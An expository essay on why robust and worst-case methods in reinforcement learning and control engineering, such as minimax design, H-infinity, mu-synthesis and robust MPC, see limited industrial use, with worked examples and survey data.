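# Why learning methods with worst-case guarantees are rarely used at scale

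## What a worst-case guarantee consists of

Worst-case design is a rule for choosing among options when nobody knows which of several descriptions of the world is correct. The chooser finds each option's worst result under any of the descriptions, then takes the option whose worst result is least bad. This "minimax" rule arose in the 1940s in statistical decision theory, then a new field. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) started from theorems about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and proved that minimax decision rules exist under fairly weak conditions. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* describes the rule's later role in many other disciplines.

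Worst-case methods are attractive because they can come with a guarantee, which is a proved statement that the result stays within some bound whenever certain conditions, called the premises, hold. A common complaint is that these methods stay in papers and textbooks while widely used systems rely on something simpler. How far this is true depends on which part of the guarantee failed in each case.

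### States, policies and values

Most of these methods make decisions in sequence and are usually described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning to act from rewards. In a shop that orders stock every Monday, the state is whatever the shop needs to know about its present position, here the number of items on the shelf. The action is the size of the order, and the reward is the week's profit. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A language model can be described the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

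The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the policy earns on average from that state onward. To work out a value one needs a model, which in this setting means a table of probabilities: with twelve items on the shelf and an order of five, how likely is each possible stock level next Monday? (A model in this sense is a description of the world. A neural network is a "model" in another sense, and only context separates the two.)

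The shop never sees the true probabilities, only past sales. The simplest approach is to estimate the probabilities from those sales and plan as if the estimate were exactly right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this by its traditional name, certainty equivalence. But returns depend on the probabilities in a complicated way, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains. A policy that does well under the estimated model may do badly under another model, even a close one.

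### The four pieces

A guarantee for the shop starts with an uncertainty set, the collection of models that the designer treats as possible. One of Grand-Clément's examples contains every model whose probabilities are all within ε of the estimates. ε is smaller where the records contain more observations.

Next comes the worst-case objective. Write π for a policy, P for a model, U for the uncertainty set and R(π, P) for the average return of π if P is true. The problem is then

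max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) ).

One can read this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model in U under which that policy performs worst. H-infinity design in control engineering has the same structure, with a controller in place of the policy. Pessimistic methods for learning from fixed data, which rank policies by a lower bound on their estimated value, also have this structure.

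An algorithm has to solve that problem, or come provably close. The guarantee also needs premises that connect U to the real world. Suppose the method for building U from data produces a set that contains the true model 95% of the time. Whenever it does, the policy's return on the true model is at least its minimum return over U. So the policy earns at least its computed worst-case return with probability 95% or more. Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise, with the premise that the data came from one fixed model. If the shop's customers change their habits, that premise fails and the theorem no longer applies to the shop.

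Much of learning theory provides a slightly different guarantee, that the learned policy is close to the best possible one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the standard form, "probably approximately correct", in which the learned policy's value is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ after a stated number of episodes. This guarantee has the same four pieces, although the uncertainty set is often implicit (for example, every problem with a given number of states and actions).

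### Two actions and three models

A one-step example shows how the worst-case objective affects a choice. Actions A and B give the following rewards under three candidate models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Action B | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Someone who weights the models equally picks B, while someone who looks at the worst case picks A. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) uses a measure between these two, called conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst fraction of the models. The measure equals the plain average when that fraction includes every model, and it becomes the worst case as the fraction shrinks to nothing. Averaging over the worst two of the three models gives 5.5 for B and 5 for A, so even a fairly cautious chooser would pick B here.

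If the designer had begun with only Models 1 and 2, the worst case for B would have been 9, and B would have been the clear choice. Adding Model 3 lowers the best worst-case payoff from 9 to 5 and changes the choice to A. Whatever the payoffs, adding a model can't raise an action's minimum payoff, because the longer list still includes every model from the shorter one. This is true of every action, so each model the designer adds to be safe either lowers the guaranteed value, which is the highest of these minimums, or leaves it unchanged.

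This causes conservatism, which means giving up performance on the true system to be safe on models that are not true. If Model 1 is correct, the chooser who took A because of Model 3 earns 5 when 10 was available. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls such a loss the "price of robustness", a term from the optimisation researchers Bertsimas and Sim. It is the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario, which the designer regards as the central case.

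Adding models provably never raises the guaranteed value, but it only tends to lower actual performance. Suppose a fourth model is added in which A yields 1 and B yields 3. The worst case is now 1 for A and 2 for B, so the chooser picks B. The guaranteed value has fallen again, but if Model 1 is true, the chooser once more gets 10.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Uncertainty sets need some measure of distance between probability distributions, and so do methods that hold a new policy close to an old one. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. To get the KL divergence of P from Q, take each outcome, compute the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), and average these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights:

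KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If P gives two answers 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of P from Q is about 0.51 and that of Q from P is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can be small even when the probability of one answer has changed enormously. Suppose a reference policy gives some strange answer with probability one in a billion, and a new policy gives it with probability one in a hundred but keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. The strange answer has become ten million times more likely, yet the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is only about 0.15. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regulariser because it lets the ratio inside it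 grow exponentially large. Many proofs need a limit on the ratio itself, which a KL penalty does not provide.

### Where proofs fail in practice

A guarantee can be correct mathematics and still be no help to a user. It happens in roughly four ways.

Sometimes nobody can check whether a premise holds. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed store of past data, depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the situations a policy would meet and the actions it would choose. Jiang and Xie describe an error bound that contains a coverage number for each policy. Knowing that number requires knowing how the environment responds to the policy, which is what the data leave uncertain. Steier describes another premise, Bellman completeness, as "rarely checkable in practice". This is the premise that the functions used to estimate values can represent the result of every step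 of the calculation.

In other cases the worst case is too hard to compute. Grand-Clément gives a proof that for general uncertainty sets, even for one fixed policy, it can be NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case return falls below a given threshold. The proof relates this question to the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. No known method solves that problem quickly on all large networks. Researchers avoid this difficulty by requiring the uncertainty set to be "rectangular", which means the imaginary opponent can choose the probabilities for each state independently of the others. The problem then becomes tractable for many such sets.

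Making a set rectangular usually means adding models to it, though, and this can lower the best guaranteed return. In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, a single unknown probability governs what happens in two different states. The worst case would be a high probability in one state and a low one in the other, but the probability must be the same in both. A policy that randomises can therefore guarantee a return of 1/4. If the probability can differ between the two states, which makes the set rectangular, the best guaranteed return drops to 0.

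A bound may also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to exclude any outcome of interest. This can happen with importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would do from episodes recorded under an old one by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have made more likely. The weight of an episode is the product of a probability ratio for each step. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin and the new one is deterministic, the weight can double at every step. The error bound that Jiang and Xie derive is then proportional to √(2^H / n), where H is the number of steps and n the number of recorded episodes. If constants are ignored, the bound for a million episodes of 20 steps is already as large as the highest possible return, so the user learns nothing from it about the new policy's return.

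Finally, a worst-case guarantee can reduce performance more than users will accept. *Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering* (2016) studied power producers who must offer electricity before they know the day's prices. A setting between 0 and 24 determined how many hours of the day the plan protected against the worst price deviation. The most profitable setting was always between 1 and 4. For the larger generating units, full protection usually earned several million less than the best setting, and in one case 12 million less.

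*A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) treats it as well known that very large uncertainty sets sometimes give decisions too conservative to be practical, and points to a long line of work on choosing better sets. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) goes further and denies that worst-case design is inherently conservative. On its account, users can vary the size of the set to see the available trade-offs between average performance and robustness, then pick one. This seems right as a description of good practice, but it changes the guarantee. A set sized to contain the truth 95% of the time supports a 95% guarantee. If users size the set for a good trade-off instead, the guarantee is only as strong as the set's probability of containing the truth, which may be unknown.

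### What grows when a system scales

"Scale" covers several quantities that affect a guarantee differently. More data usually helps, since the designer can shrink the uncertainty set and still expect it to contain the truth. The benefit grows slowly. At the standard rate that Steier reports, halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many episodes.

Larger neural networks can represent more of the ways the world might be, which makes some of a guarantee's premises more plausible. But they also move the method away from the simple settings, often tables or linear functions, for which researchers have both a proof and a fast algorithm.

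Almost every guarantee weakens as tasks get longer. For problems small enough to list in a table, Steier gives the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimum as the number of states times the number of actions times the cube of the horizon (the number of steps in the task), divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors. A problem with a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, would need on the order of ten trillion episodes to come within one unit of reward of the optimum. This figure is for the hardest problem of that size, and a problem with helpful structure can need far fewer episodes.

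The number of deployments matters because most guarantees allow a small probability of failure. If a firm builds 500 controllers from 500 independent data sets, each with a 99% guarantee, the guarantees alone allow a more than 99% chance that at least one controller falls short of its bound. If the firm instead installs one controller on 500 identical machines, they all depend on the same data set, so if the uncertainty set excludes the true system, it does so for every machine.

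### Three fates

A method with a guarantee can meet one of three fates when people try to use it on a large problem.

- Practitioners drop the method and use something else.
- They keep the method, or a simpler imitation of it, in conditions where the proof no longer applies.
- The premises hold well enough in use that the guarantee still covers the system.

The middle case is the easiest to misread. Jiang and Xie describe an uncertainty penalty with a guarantee proven for linear functions. A common heuristic applies the same formula to the last layer of a neural network, which they note breaks the guarantee. The penalty may still be very useful, but only experiments can show that.

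The same method can also be practical for one task and not for another. Importance sampling is close to useless for evaluating a very different policy over a long task. Jiang and Xie point out that industry does use it when each decision stands alone, as in choosing which item to show a visitor. With one step there are no ratios to multiply, and operators often add a little random exploration so that the coverage premise holds by design.

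## Designing controllers for the worst case

Control engineers turned to worst-case design in the late 1970s, after controllers that were optimal in theory had done badly in realistic studies. A controller reads measurements from a machine and uses them to set the machine's inputs. The leading design method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear model of the machine and normally distributed random disturbances. It finds the controller with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty grows with the square of the machine's deviations from their targets and the square of its inputs.

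*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes the field in 1975 as in crisis. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader, a military jet, was also disappointing. The theory guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller if the designer started from a sufficiently accurate model, but it did not specify how accurate the model had to be.

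### Margins with and without the full state

A feedback loop is unstable if small disturbances grow instead of dying out. Its stability margin is how large a given kind of model error can be before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the plant's response can be than the model predicts, and the phase margin is how much extra lag there can be, measured in degrees of a sine wave's cycle.

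One part of LQG theory, the linear quadratic (LQ) regulator, did have guaranteed margins. It applies to plants whose sensors measure the whole state, such as every position and velocity. Safonov and Fan credit a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong with proving that an LQ loop stays stable if each input's gain falls by up to half (6 decibels) or rises by any amount. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans showed that the loop also tolerates phase shifts of up to 60 degrees.

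Few plants have a sensor for every state variable. LQG therefore adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the model and the available measurements, and the regulator acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. This is a form of certainty equivalence. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the combined controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

The proof is a plant with two state variables, a control input u, a disturbance w, and a sensor that reads only x₁, with noise v:

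dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The designer minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on deviations relative to effort. The disturbance has intensity σ, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal regulator sets u to −f times the estimate of x₁ + x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both state estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

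Suppose the actuator delivers m times the input that the controller commands, while the filter is still designed for m = 1. The loop is stable only if every coefficient of its fourth-degree characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)df, so the loop becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and any gain more than 1% too high destabilises the loop. If q and σ are both 9,600, the limit is 0.01%. Even when q and σ are small, f and d are above 4, so a gain 6.25% too high always destabilises the loop. With sensors on both state variables, an LQ regulator for the same plant would tolerate any increase in gain. According to control folklore, large values of q and σ make a loop less sensitive, but in this example they make it more fragile.

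A counterexample refutes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical LQG designs are fragile. Doyle concluded only that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as their classical colleagues did. In *40 years of robust control*, the slides of a conference workshop with several lecturers, Doyle (2014) granted that LQG "isn't completely useless" and that known adjustments help.

### Loop gain

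To guarantee stability against a whole set of model errors, engineers needed a way to measure an error's size. When a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by a factor called the gain. The H-infinity norm of a system G, written ‖G‖∞, is its highest gain at any frequency. For example, a smoothing filter with gain 1/√(1 + ω²) at frequency ω has norm 1, because it passes constant signals (ω = 0) unchanged and weakens all higher frequencies. For a system with several inputs and outputs, the gain at each frequency is the greatest amplification over all combinations of inputs, which equals the largest singular value of the system's frequency-response matrix.

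LQG averages over random noise, while the H-infinity norm measures the worst case, which is the damage an opponent could do by putting all the disturbance's energy at the most harmful frequency. Doyle (1996) admits in *Robust and optimal control* that this would seem a misguided way to describe noise. Engineers accepted it because the same norm also measures model error: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

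The small gain theorem links the norm to stability. An unknown but stable model error Δ forms a feedback loop with a known stable system G, which contains the nominal plant and its controller. The loop is stable if ‖G‖∞ times ‖Δ‖∞ is below 1. For example, if the norms are 4 and 0.2, each pass around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most 0.8, so the total effect of a disturbance of size 1 is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

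In the 1960s, the small-gain theorem gave engineers only a sufficient condition for stability. Robust control theorists later proved the converse, that if ‖G‖∞ is greater than 1/ε, some stable Δ with a norm below ε destabilises the loop. The test is therefore exact for the set of all errors smaller than ε, and any conservatism about stability must come from the choice of that set.

### Solving for the controller

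H-infinity synthesis finds the controller that minimises the norm from disturbances to errors. This is the game described earlier, except that the opponent picks a disturbance instead of a model. Keith Glover's lecture in Doyle's workshop gives the method, which under some technical assumptions goes like this:

1. Choose a target γ for the norm.
2. Solve two matrix equations, one for the regulator and one for the estimator. They are of the Riccati type, which LQG also uses.
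3. Check that both solutions exist and are positive semidefinite, and that the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ². If so, formulas give a controller that achieves γ. If not, no controller does.
4. Lower γ after a success, raise it after a failure, and repeat.

In one of the workshop's examples, the search started with the range from 0 to 2.90. It failed at 1.45, succeeded at 2.18, and ended at 1.54 after ten trials. The resulting controller contains a state estimator, as an LQG controller does, but its estimates are calculated for the worst disturbance instead of an average one.

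George Zames introduced the H-infinity approach to control in 1981. The first general solution, from 1984, needed heavy computation. Doyle dates simple formulas for the solution to the late 1980s. Since then, designers have been able to solve this worst-case problem to any accuracy they need, so computation does not limit the approach.

### Who supplies the uncertainty set

The guarantee covers whatever errors the designer specifies. The designer specifies them with weights, functions of frequency that scale each signal and each model error so that size 1 means "as large as we expect". Gary Balas's lecture in the same workshop has weights for commands, disturbances, sensor noise, actuator use and tracking errors, as well as model error. For a fighter aircraft, the command weight reflects a stick that travels 3 inches and pilots who can move it at up to about 2 cycles per second.

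Measurements can settle some of these weights, but the weight for model error is harder to set, as Lehtomaki (1981) explained in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*. Engineers can calculate how close a modelled loop is to instability. To judge whether the errors it tolerates include those expected in a particular machine, they must also understand the machine's physics and the assumptions behind the model. Model builders rarely state the range of inputs for which their model is reasonable, and Lehtomaki complains that there is no "truth in modelling" law. So nobody can fully check the guarantee's premise that the tolerated errors include the expected ones.

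A cautious designer can't simply assume a very large set of possible model errors, because guarding against all of them can mean giving up performance. Lehtomaki points out that for a plant that is already stable, the most robust controller is no feedback at all. The system then stays stable under every model error that leaves the plant itself stable, but nothing improves its performance.

Simple sets also include plants that can't exist. Roy Smith's example in the workshop is a process with an uncertain gain, time constant and delay, each known to within 15%. At any one frequency, the responses of all these plants form a small region of the complex plane. The small gain test requires a disk, so the designer draws one around the region. At very low frequencies the real plants differ almost entirely in gain, but a disk wide enough to cover them also contains plants that shift the phase by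 more than 8 degrees, and the controller has to be safe for those too.

### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, written μ, removes much of this waste by keeping track of which errors are separate. Suppose a machine has several uncertain components. One can collect their errors in a matrix Δ that has a block for each component and zeros elsewhere. If M is the response of the rest of the loop at some frequency, then

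μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

with μ = 0 if there is no such Δ. The determinant is zero when the loop is on the edge of instability. If the nominal loop is stable and μ is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every allowed error of size up to 1.

Suppose two components have errors δ₁ and δ₂, and M has the rows (0, 4) and (0.01, 0). The determinant is 1 − 0.04δ₁δ₂, which is zero when δ₁δ₂ = 25. The smallest errors that satisfy this have size 5 each, so μ = 0.2 and the structured test proves stability for errors below 5. A test that ignores the structure uses the largest singular value of M, which is 4, and so proves stability only for errors below 0.25, one twentieth of that limit. That test allows for a spurious connection from one component to the other, which would destabilise the loop at size 0.25 but does not exist in the machine.

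Computing μ is much harder in general. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that the problem is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real numbers, such as an uncertain mass. They concluded that exact methods were probably futile except for small problems. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extended the result to complex errors, which engineers use to represent dynamics missing from the model.

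Engineers therefore compute bounds on μ. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) reports that research has also come to focus on these bounds. To find the upper bound, engineers multiply each block row of M by a positive number and divide the matching columns by the same number. This scaling changes the largest singular value but not μ, and the bound is the smallest value that the largest singular value can reach. In the example, scaling turns the entries 4 and 0.01 both into 0.2, and the bound is exact. The bound is always exact for up to three complex blocks, and *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) extends this to five when M is real. In general, *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes, the gap between μ and the bound can be arbitrarily large.

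Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, but designers can often use bounds instead. An upper bound below 1 proves that the loop is stable, though it may overestimate μ. A lower bound comes with a specific error that destabilises the loop, and if the two bounds are close, they determine μ almost exactly. Balas reports that μ and its upper bound are often close. On benchmark problems, ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, found that the best lower-bound algorithms were very accurate and fast. For spacecraft, *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) includes such bounds in the last step of its design process, where the engineer validates stability and performance.

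### D-K iteration

Checking a given controller is easier than finding the best one. Mu-synthesis is the search for the controller K that minimizes the peak of μ over all frequencies. The calculation includes a fictitious error block representing the performance requirement, so a peak of at most 1 means the loop is stable and meets its specification for every model in the set.

No known method solves this problem in general. The usual approach, D-K iteration, replaces μ with its upper bound and alternates between two problems that engineers can solve. One is to find the controller K with the scalings D fixed, which is an ordinary H-infinity problem. The other is to hold K fixed, compute the best scalings at a grid of frequencies, and fit smooth functions to them.

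Optimising the controller and the scaling in turn can miss the best solution. Balas's lecture gives a 1985 example by Doyle and Chu in which the controller and the scaling are single numbers, Q and d. The aim is to minimise the largest singular value of the matrix with rows (−1, d) and (Q/d, 1). For a given Q the best d is √Q, and for a given d the best Q is d². An iteration that starts at Q = 4 therefore sets d = 2, keeps Q at 4 and stops with a value of about 2.24, although setting Q = 0 and making d very small would bring the value close to 1.

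Balas calls this the procedure's biggest limitation, since the search may not reach even a local minimum, but adds that the procedure appears to work well on many engineering problems. The engineer can still compute the upper bound on μ for any controller the procedure produces, and that bound is a valid proof for the model and the declared set. But the engineer has no proof that this controller is the best one, or that a failed search means no good controller exists.

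### What the guarantee costs

A worked example in Doyle's workshop compares two controllers for a re-entry vehicle similar to the X-38, an emergency return craft for the International Space Station. Wind-tunnel tests had given only ranges for nine aerodynamic coefficients. The μ controller, designed by D-K iteration, accounted for these ranges, while the H-infinity controller did not.

| | H-infinity controller | Mu controller |
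|---|---|---|
| Cost on the nominal model (lower is better) | 1.54 | 2.50 |
| Coefficient errors with proven stability, as a share of the stated ranges | 67% | 116% |
| States in the controller | 18 | 28 |

The difference in nominal cost, about 63%, is a direct measure of conservatism. The two controllers' simulated responses nevertheless looked similar, both on the nominal model and in 25 simulations with randomly drawn coefficients. But worst-case analysis found a combination of coefficients within the stated ranges that made the H-infinity loop unstable and hardly affected the μ loop. This is the best argument for worst-case methods in the example, because an engineer relying on the random tests would have missed the problem.

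Even so, the μ controller's peak was about 2.5, well above the specified 1. This limits the cost to 2.5 only for coefficient errors up to 40% of the stated ranges. Over the full ranges, the worst-case cost was 13.2.

Both controllers are also far more complicated than the vehicle model, which has four states. Sensors and actuators add nine, and the weights and the ideal response add five, so the full weighted model has 18. The standard H-infinity controller has as many states as that model, and the scalings from D-K iteration bring the μ controller to 28. The example then reduces the μ controller to between 5 and 12 states. The original proof doesn't cover a reduced controller, which may fail to stabilise even the nominal plant, so the engineer has to repeat the analysis for each version.

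### Doyle's later verdict

In the 2014 slides, Doyle returned to the 1978 question of whether anything can have guaranteed margins. He answered "No, not in general", because it depends on the plant. If an unstable plant's deviations grow like e^(pt) and the controller reacts after a delay τ, the peak gain from sensor noise to error is at least e^(pτ) for any controller. By the small gain test, no controller can then guarantee stability for all relative model errors if those errors can exceed e^(−pτ). For a person balancing a stick on one hand with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, this limit is about 39% for a one-metre stick and about 15% for a 25-centimetre one. A poor design method can produce a controller that tolerates much smaller errors than the limit allows.

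Doyle also asked whether μ and H-infinity are a panacea. The first answer on the slide is "Yes! Or so it seemed at the time?" and the second is "No!" A sketch in the slides places H-infinity among the methods that are fast and easy to verify but apply only to special problems. It places methods that tune a controller of fixed structure, or that re-plan the inputs at every step, closer to the general end, where computation is slower and verification is harder.

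## What industry used in place of robust synthesis

Industry uses model predictive control (MPC) far more widely than H-infinity or mu-synthesis. MPC re-plans a machine's inputs at every step, and Doyle placed it near the general end of his sketch. The most common method is the older and simpler PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which sets an input to a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Engineers can generally install one without a model of the process and tune it by well-known rules (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

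### The 2018 survey

In March 2018 the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) surveyed its 77 members, and 66 answered. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, report that 91% of respondents thought PID control had high impact in practice. The table gives the same measure for four advanced methods, with the number of respondents who had a background in each sector. Adaptive control adjusts its own parameters while it runs, and nonlinear control uses models that are not linear.

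| Share seeing high current impact | All (66) | Process industry (34) | Aerospace (14) | Automotive (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 62% | 59% | 64% | 60% |
| Robust control | 26% | 9% | 36% | 10% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 9% | 36% | 20% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 9% | 29% | 30% |

The sector figures come from very few people. The 36% for robust control in aerospace represents five respondents, and the 10% in the automotive sector represents one. IFAC (2019) found it regrettable that "crown jewels of control theory" had scored so low. The members were somewhat more hopeful about the next five years, with 42% expecting high impact from robust control and 85% from MPC.

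These are the opinions of committee members, half of them from one sector, not a count of controllers in use. Samad and colleagues think the members underestimated the advanced methods. Several knew of successful products whose manufacturers had never publicised their use of such methods. But the gap between MPC and robust control is too wide for this to explain fully, at least in the process industry, where 44% of respondents said robust control had low or no impact.

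Most of the process industry never adopted robust synthesis in the first place. Samad and colleagues trace model predictive control (MPC) to industrial practice rather than academic research. The first accounts of working MPC systems appeared in 1978 and 1980, just before Zames introduced the H-infinity approach. By 2003, engineers had used five commercial MPC products in several thousand applications, mostly in refineries and chemical plants.

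*Robust controller design* (Ionescu, Dulf and colleagues, 2020) describes H-infinity control as still less widely used in industry than PID. Process engineers, it says, prefer specifications in familiar terms, such as settling time, and controllers that run on the equipment they already have. Poor performance is probably not the main reason H-infinity is used less. The paper tested both controllers on an electric motor with two levels of mismatch in its brake. The H-infinity controller overshot its target by 10% to 13% and the PID controller by 37% to 43%, while both settled in about two seconds. One motor can't show which performs better in general, and a different PID tuning might have done better.

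Buyers may also have other priorities. In another survey for the IFAC committee, 31 respondents from the process industry ranked what should drive improvements in their next generation of products and processes. Cost reduction came first, followed by quality and by availability and reliability. Samad and colleagues add that control research rarely discusses cost reduction as an aim.

### How model predictive control works

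An MPC controller repeats four steps at regular intervals:

1. Measure or estimate the present state of the plant.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of N future inputs with the lowest predicted cost, subject to limits on the inputs and perhaps on the states.
3. Apply only the first input in the sequence.
4. At the next interval, measure again and start over.

The predicted cost of a plan is

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N),

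where xᵢ and uᵢ are the predicted state and input i steps ahead. The stage cost ℓ penalises deviations from the target and use of the inputs. The terminal cost V stands in for everything that happens after the plan ends.

According to Mayne's *Robust and Stochastic MPC* (2015), the big attraction of model predictive control (MPC) is that the engineer doesn't have to work out a control law for every possible state in advance. The computer only has to find a sequence of inputs for the plant's current state. MPC also handles limits directly, such as a valve's maximum opening. In a typical plant, it adjusts the targets of the PID loops beneath it.

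Ordinary, or "nominal", MPC plans as if the model were exact and no disturbances would occur, which makes it a form of certainty equivalence. It detects errors only at the next measurement. Rawlings and McAllister (2023), in *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control*, found the whole idea in a 1967 textbook, which presented it as common knowledge. Engineers then lacked computers fast enough to re-solve the problem in real time. Honeywell's system for ethylene plants now runs 15 to 30 such controllers in a plant, each re-planning every 30 to 60 seconds.

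Nominal MPC can have a guarantee of its own. A plan can have a low cost over N steps but leave the plant in a state from which no later plan can meet the limits. To rule this out, the designer requires every plan to end in a terminal set, a region in which some simple controller can hold the plant forever without breaking a limit. If a plan exists now, one then also exists at the next step, because the old plan still meets the limits when its first input is dropped and one input from the simple controller is added at the end. This property is called recursive feasibility. If the simple controller also lowers V by at least the stage cost at each step, the cost of the best plan keeps falling and the plant settles at its target. But the argument assumes that the plant ends up exactly where the model predicted.

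### Planning for every disturbance

Min-max MPC drops that assumption. It minimises the worst cost over all disturbances in a declared set and requires the limits to hold for all of them. At a 1988 workshop in Houston, researchers from Shell applied it to the company's standard test problem. Rawlings and McAllister recall that the audience was puzzled to see that the result was no more robust than nominal MPC. David Mayne, a control theorist, explained why a few years later.

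A system from *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (McAllister and Rawlings, 2022) shows the problem. Its state x is a single number, and the next state is x + u + w, where the input u can be anything from −2 to 2 and the disturbance w anything from −1 to 1. If the controller commits to a fixed sequence of inputs, the disturbances can move the state by as much as 5 in either direction after five steps, and no choice of inputs narrows that range. If the state has to stay between −4 and 4, no fixed five-step plan can guarantee this. But if the state starts at zero and the controller sets u to −x at every step, the state never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

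The remedy is to plan with policies, which make each future input depend on the state at that time. Designers cannot search over all possible policies, so they restrict the search to a simple family, such as a fixed multiple of the state plus an adjustable offset.

The problem still grows very quickly. Mayne counts the state constraints as the number of steps times the number of limits per step times the number of disturbance sequences. For a linear plant, only the extreme sequences need to be checked. With two extreme values per step and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, so 50 limits per step produce 512,000 constraints, compared with 500 in nominal MPC. The worst-case cost adds another constraint for each sequence. For a nonlinear plant, the number of sequences to check can be infinite.

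Checking a random sample of disturbance sequences takes less computation, and it can give a guarantee that holds with a chosen high probability. For a problem the process industry would consider modest, with 150 states, 50 inputs and about 50 limits on outputs, Mayne calculates that the sample must contain several thousand sequences, which gives roughly 100,000 constraints. Even nominal MPC can only use a horizon of about ten steps on a problem of this size, and a large plant may have 283 inputs and 603 outputs.

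Tube MPC avoids most of this growth. For a linear plant whose next state is Ax + Bu + w, Mayne (2019), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?*, sets it out like this:

1. Plan a trajectory of states x̄ and inputs ū for a plant without disturbances.
2. Apply the input u = ū + K(x − x̄), where K is a fixed gain that pulls the real state back towards the planned one.
3. The gap e = x − x̄ then changes by the rule e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. This rule doesn't involve the plan, so the designer can calculate in advance how large the gap can become.
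4. Tighten the limits on x̄ and ū by enough to leave room for the gap and for the corrections.

In the one-number plant, K = −1 makes each gap equal to the latest disturbance, so the gap never exceeds 1 and the limit of 4 on the state becomes a limit of 3 on the plan. Each original limit has one tightened version, so the problem the computer solves at each interval is about as large as in nominal MPC. The method is conservative because, after the first step, the plan can use only half of the input's range, leaving the other half for corrections that may need it. For nonlinear plants, the size of the gap is hard to calculate in advance, and the method loses much of its simplicity.

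### Mayne's critique

In a 2015 paper, Mayne, who had built much of the theory of robust MPC, asked whether research in the field was heading in the right direction. His main complaint was that many proposals were too complex for the process industry, the largest user of MPC.

Engineers in industry avoid hard limits on states because, if something outside the model pushes the plant past one, the optimisation problem may have no solution and the controller then needs a separate recovery procedure. A terminal set is also a hard limit, so they usually leave it out too. Software also can't reliably compute the usual kind of terminal set, a region with flat faces, for large problems. Without hard state limits or terminal sets, industry routinely solves problems with hundreds of states and thousands of constraints.

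The other difficulty is maintenance. A car maker can have experts perfect one controller and then install it in many cars. Process plants are all different, and their operators have to maintain the controllers, usually without expert training. Too few engineers have the skills that more complex versions need. Mayne recommends showing operators the predicted path of important variables so they can see what the controller is doing. This is harder with some robust versions, because when the controller optimises over fixed sequences or too simple a family of policies, its predictions can be far from what the plant later does.

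Industry thus does without several parts of the theory:

| What the theory offers | What the proof needs | What process plants mostly use |
|---|---|---|
| A solvable problem at every step | A terminal set | Soft limits on states |
| Settling at the target | A terminal cost and terminal set | A long enough horizon, and tuning |
| Limits that hold for every declared disturbance | A correct disturbance set and tightened limits | Penalties for violations, and supervision by operators |

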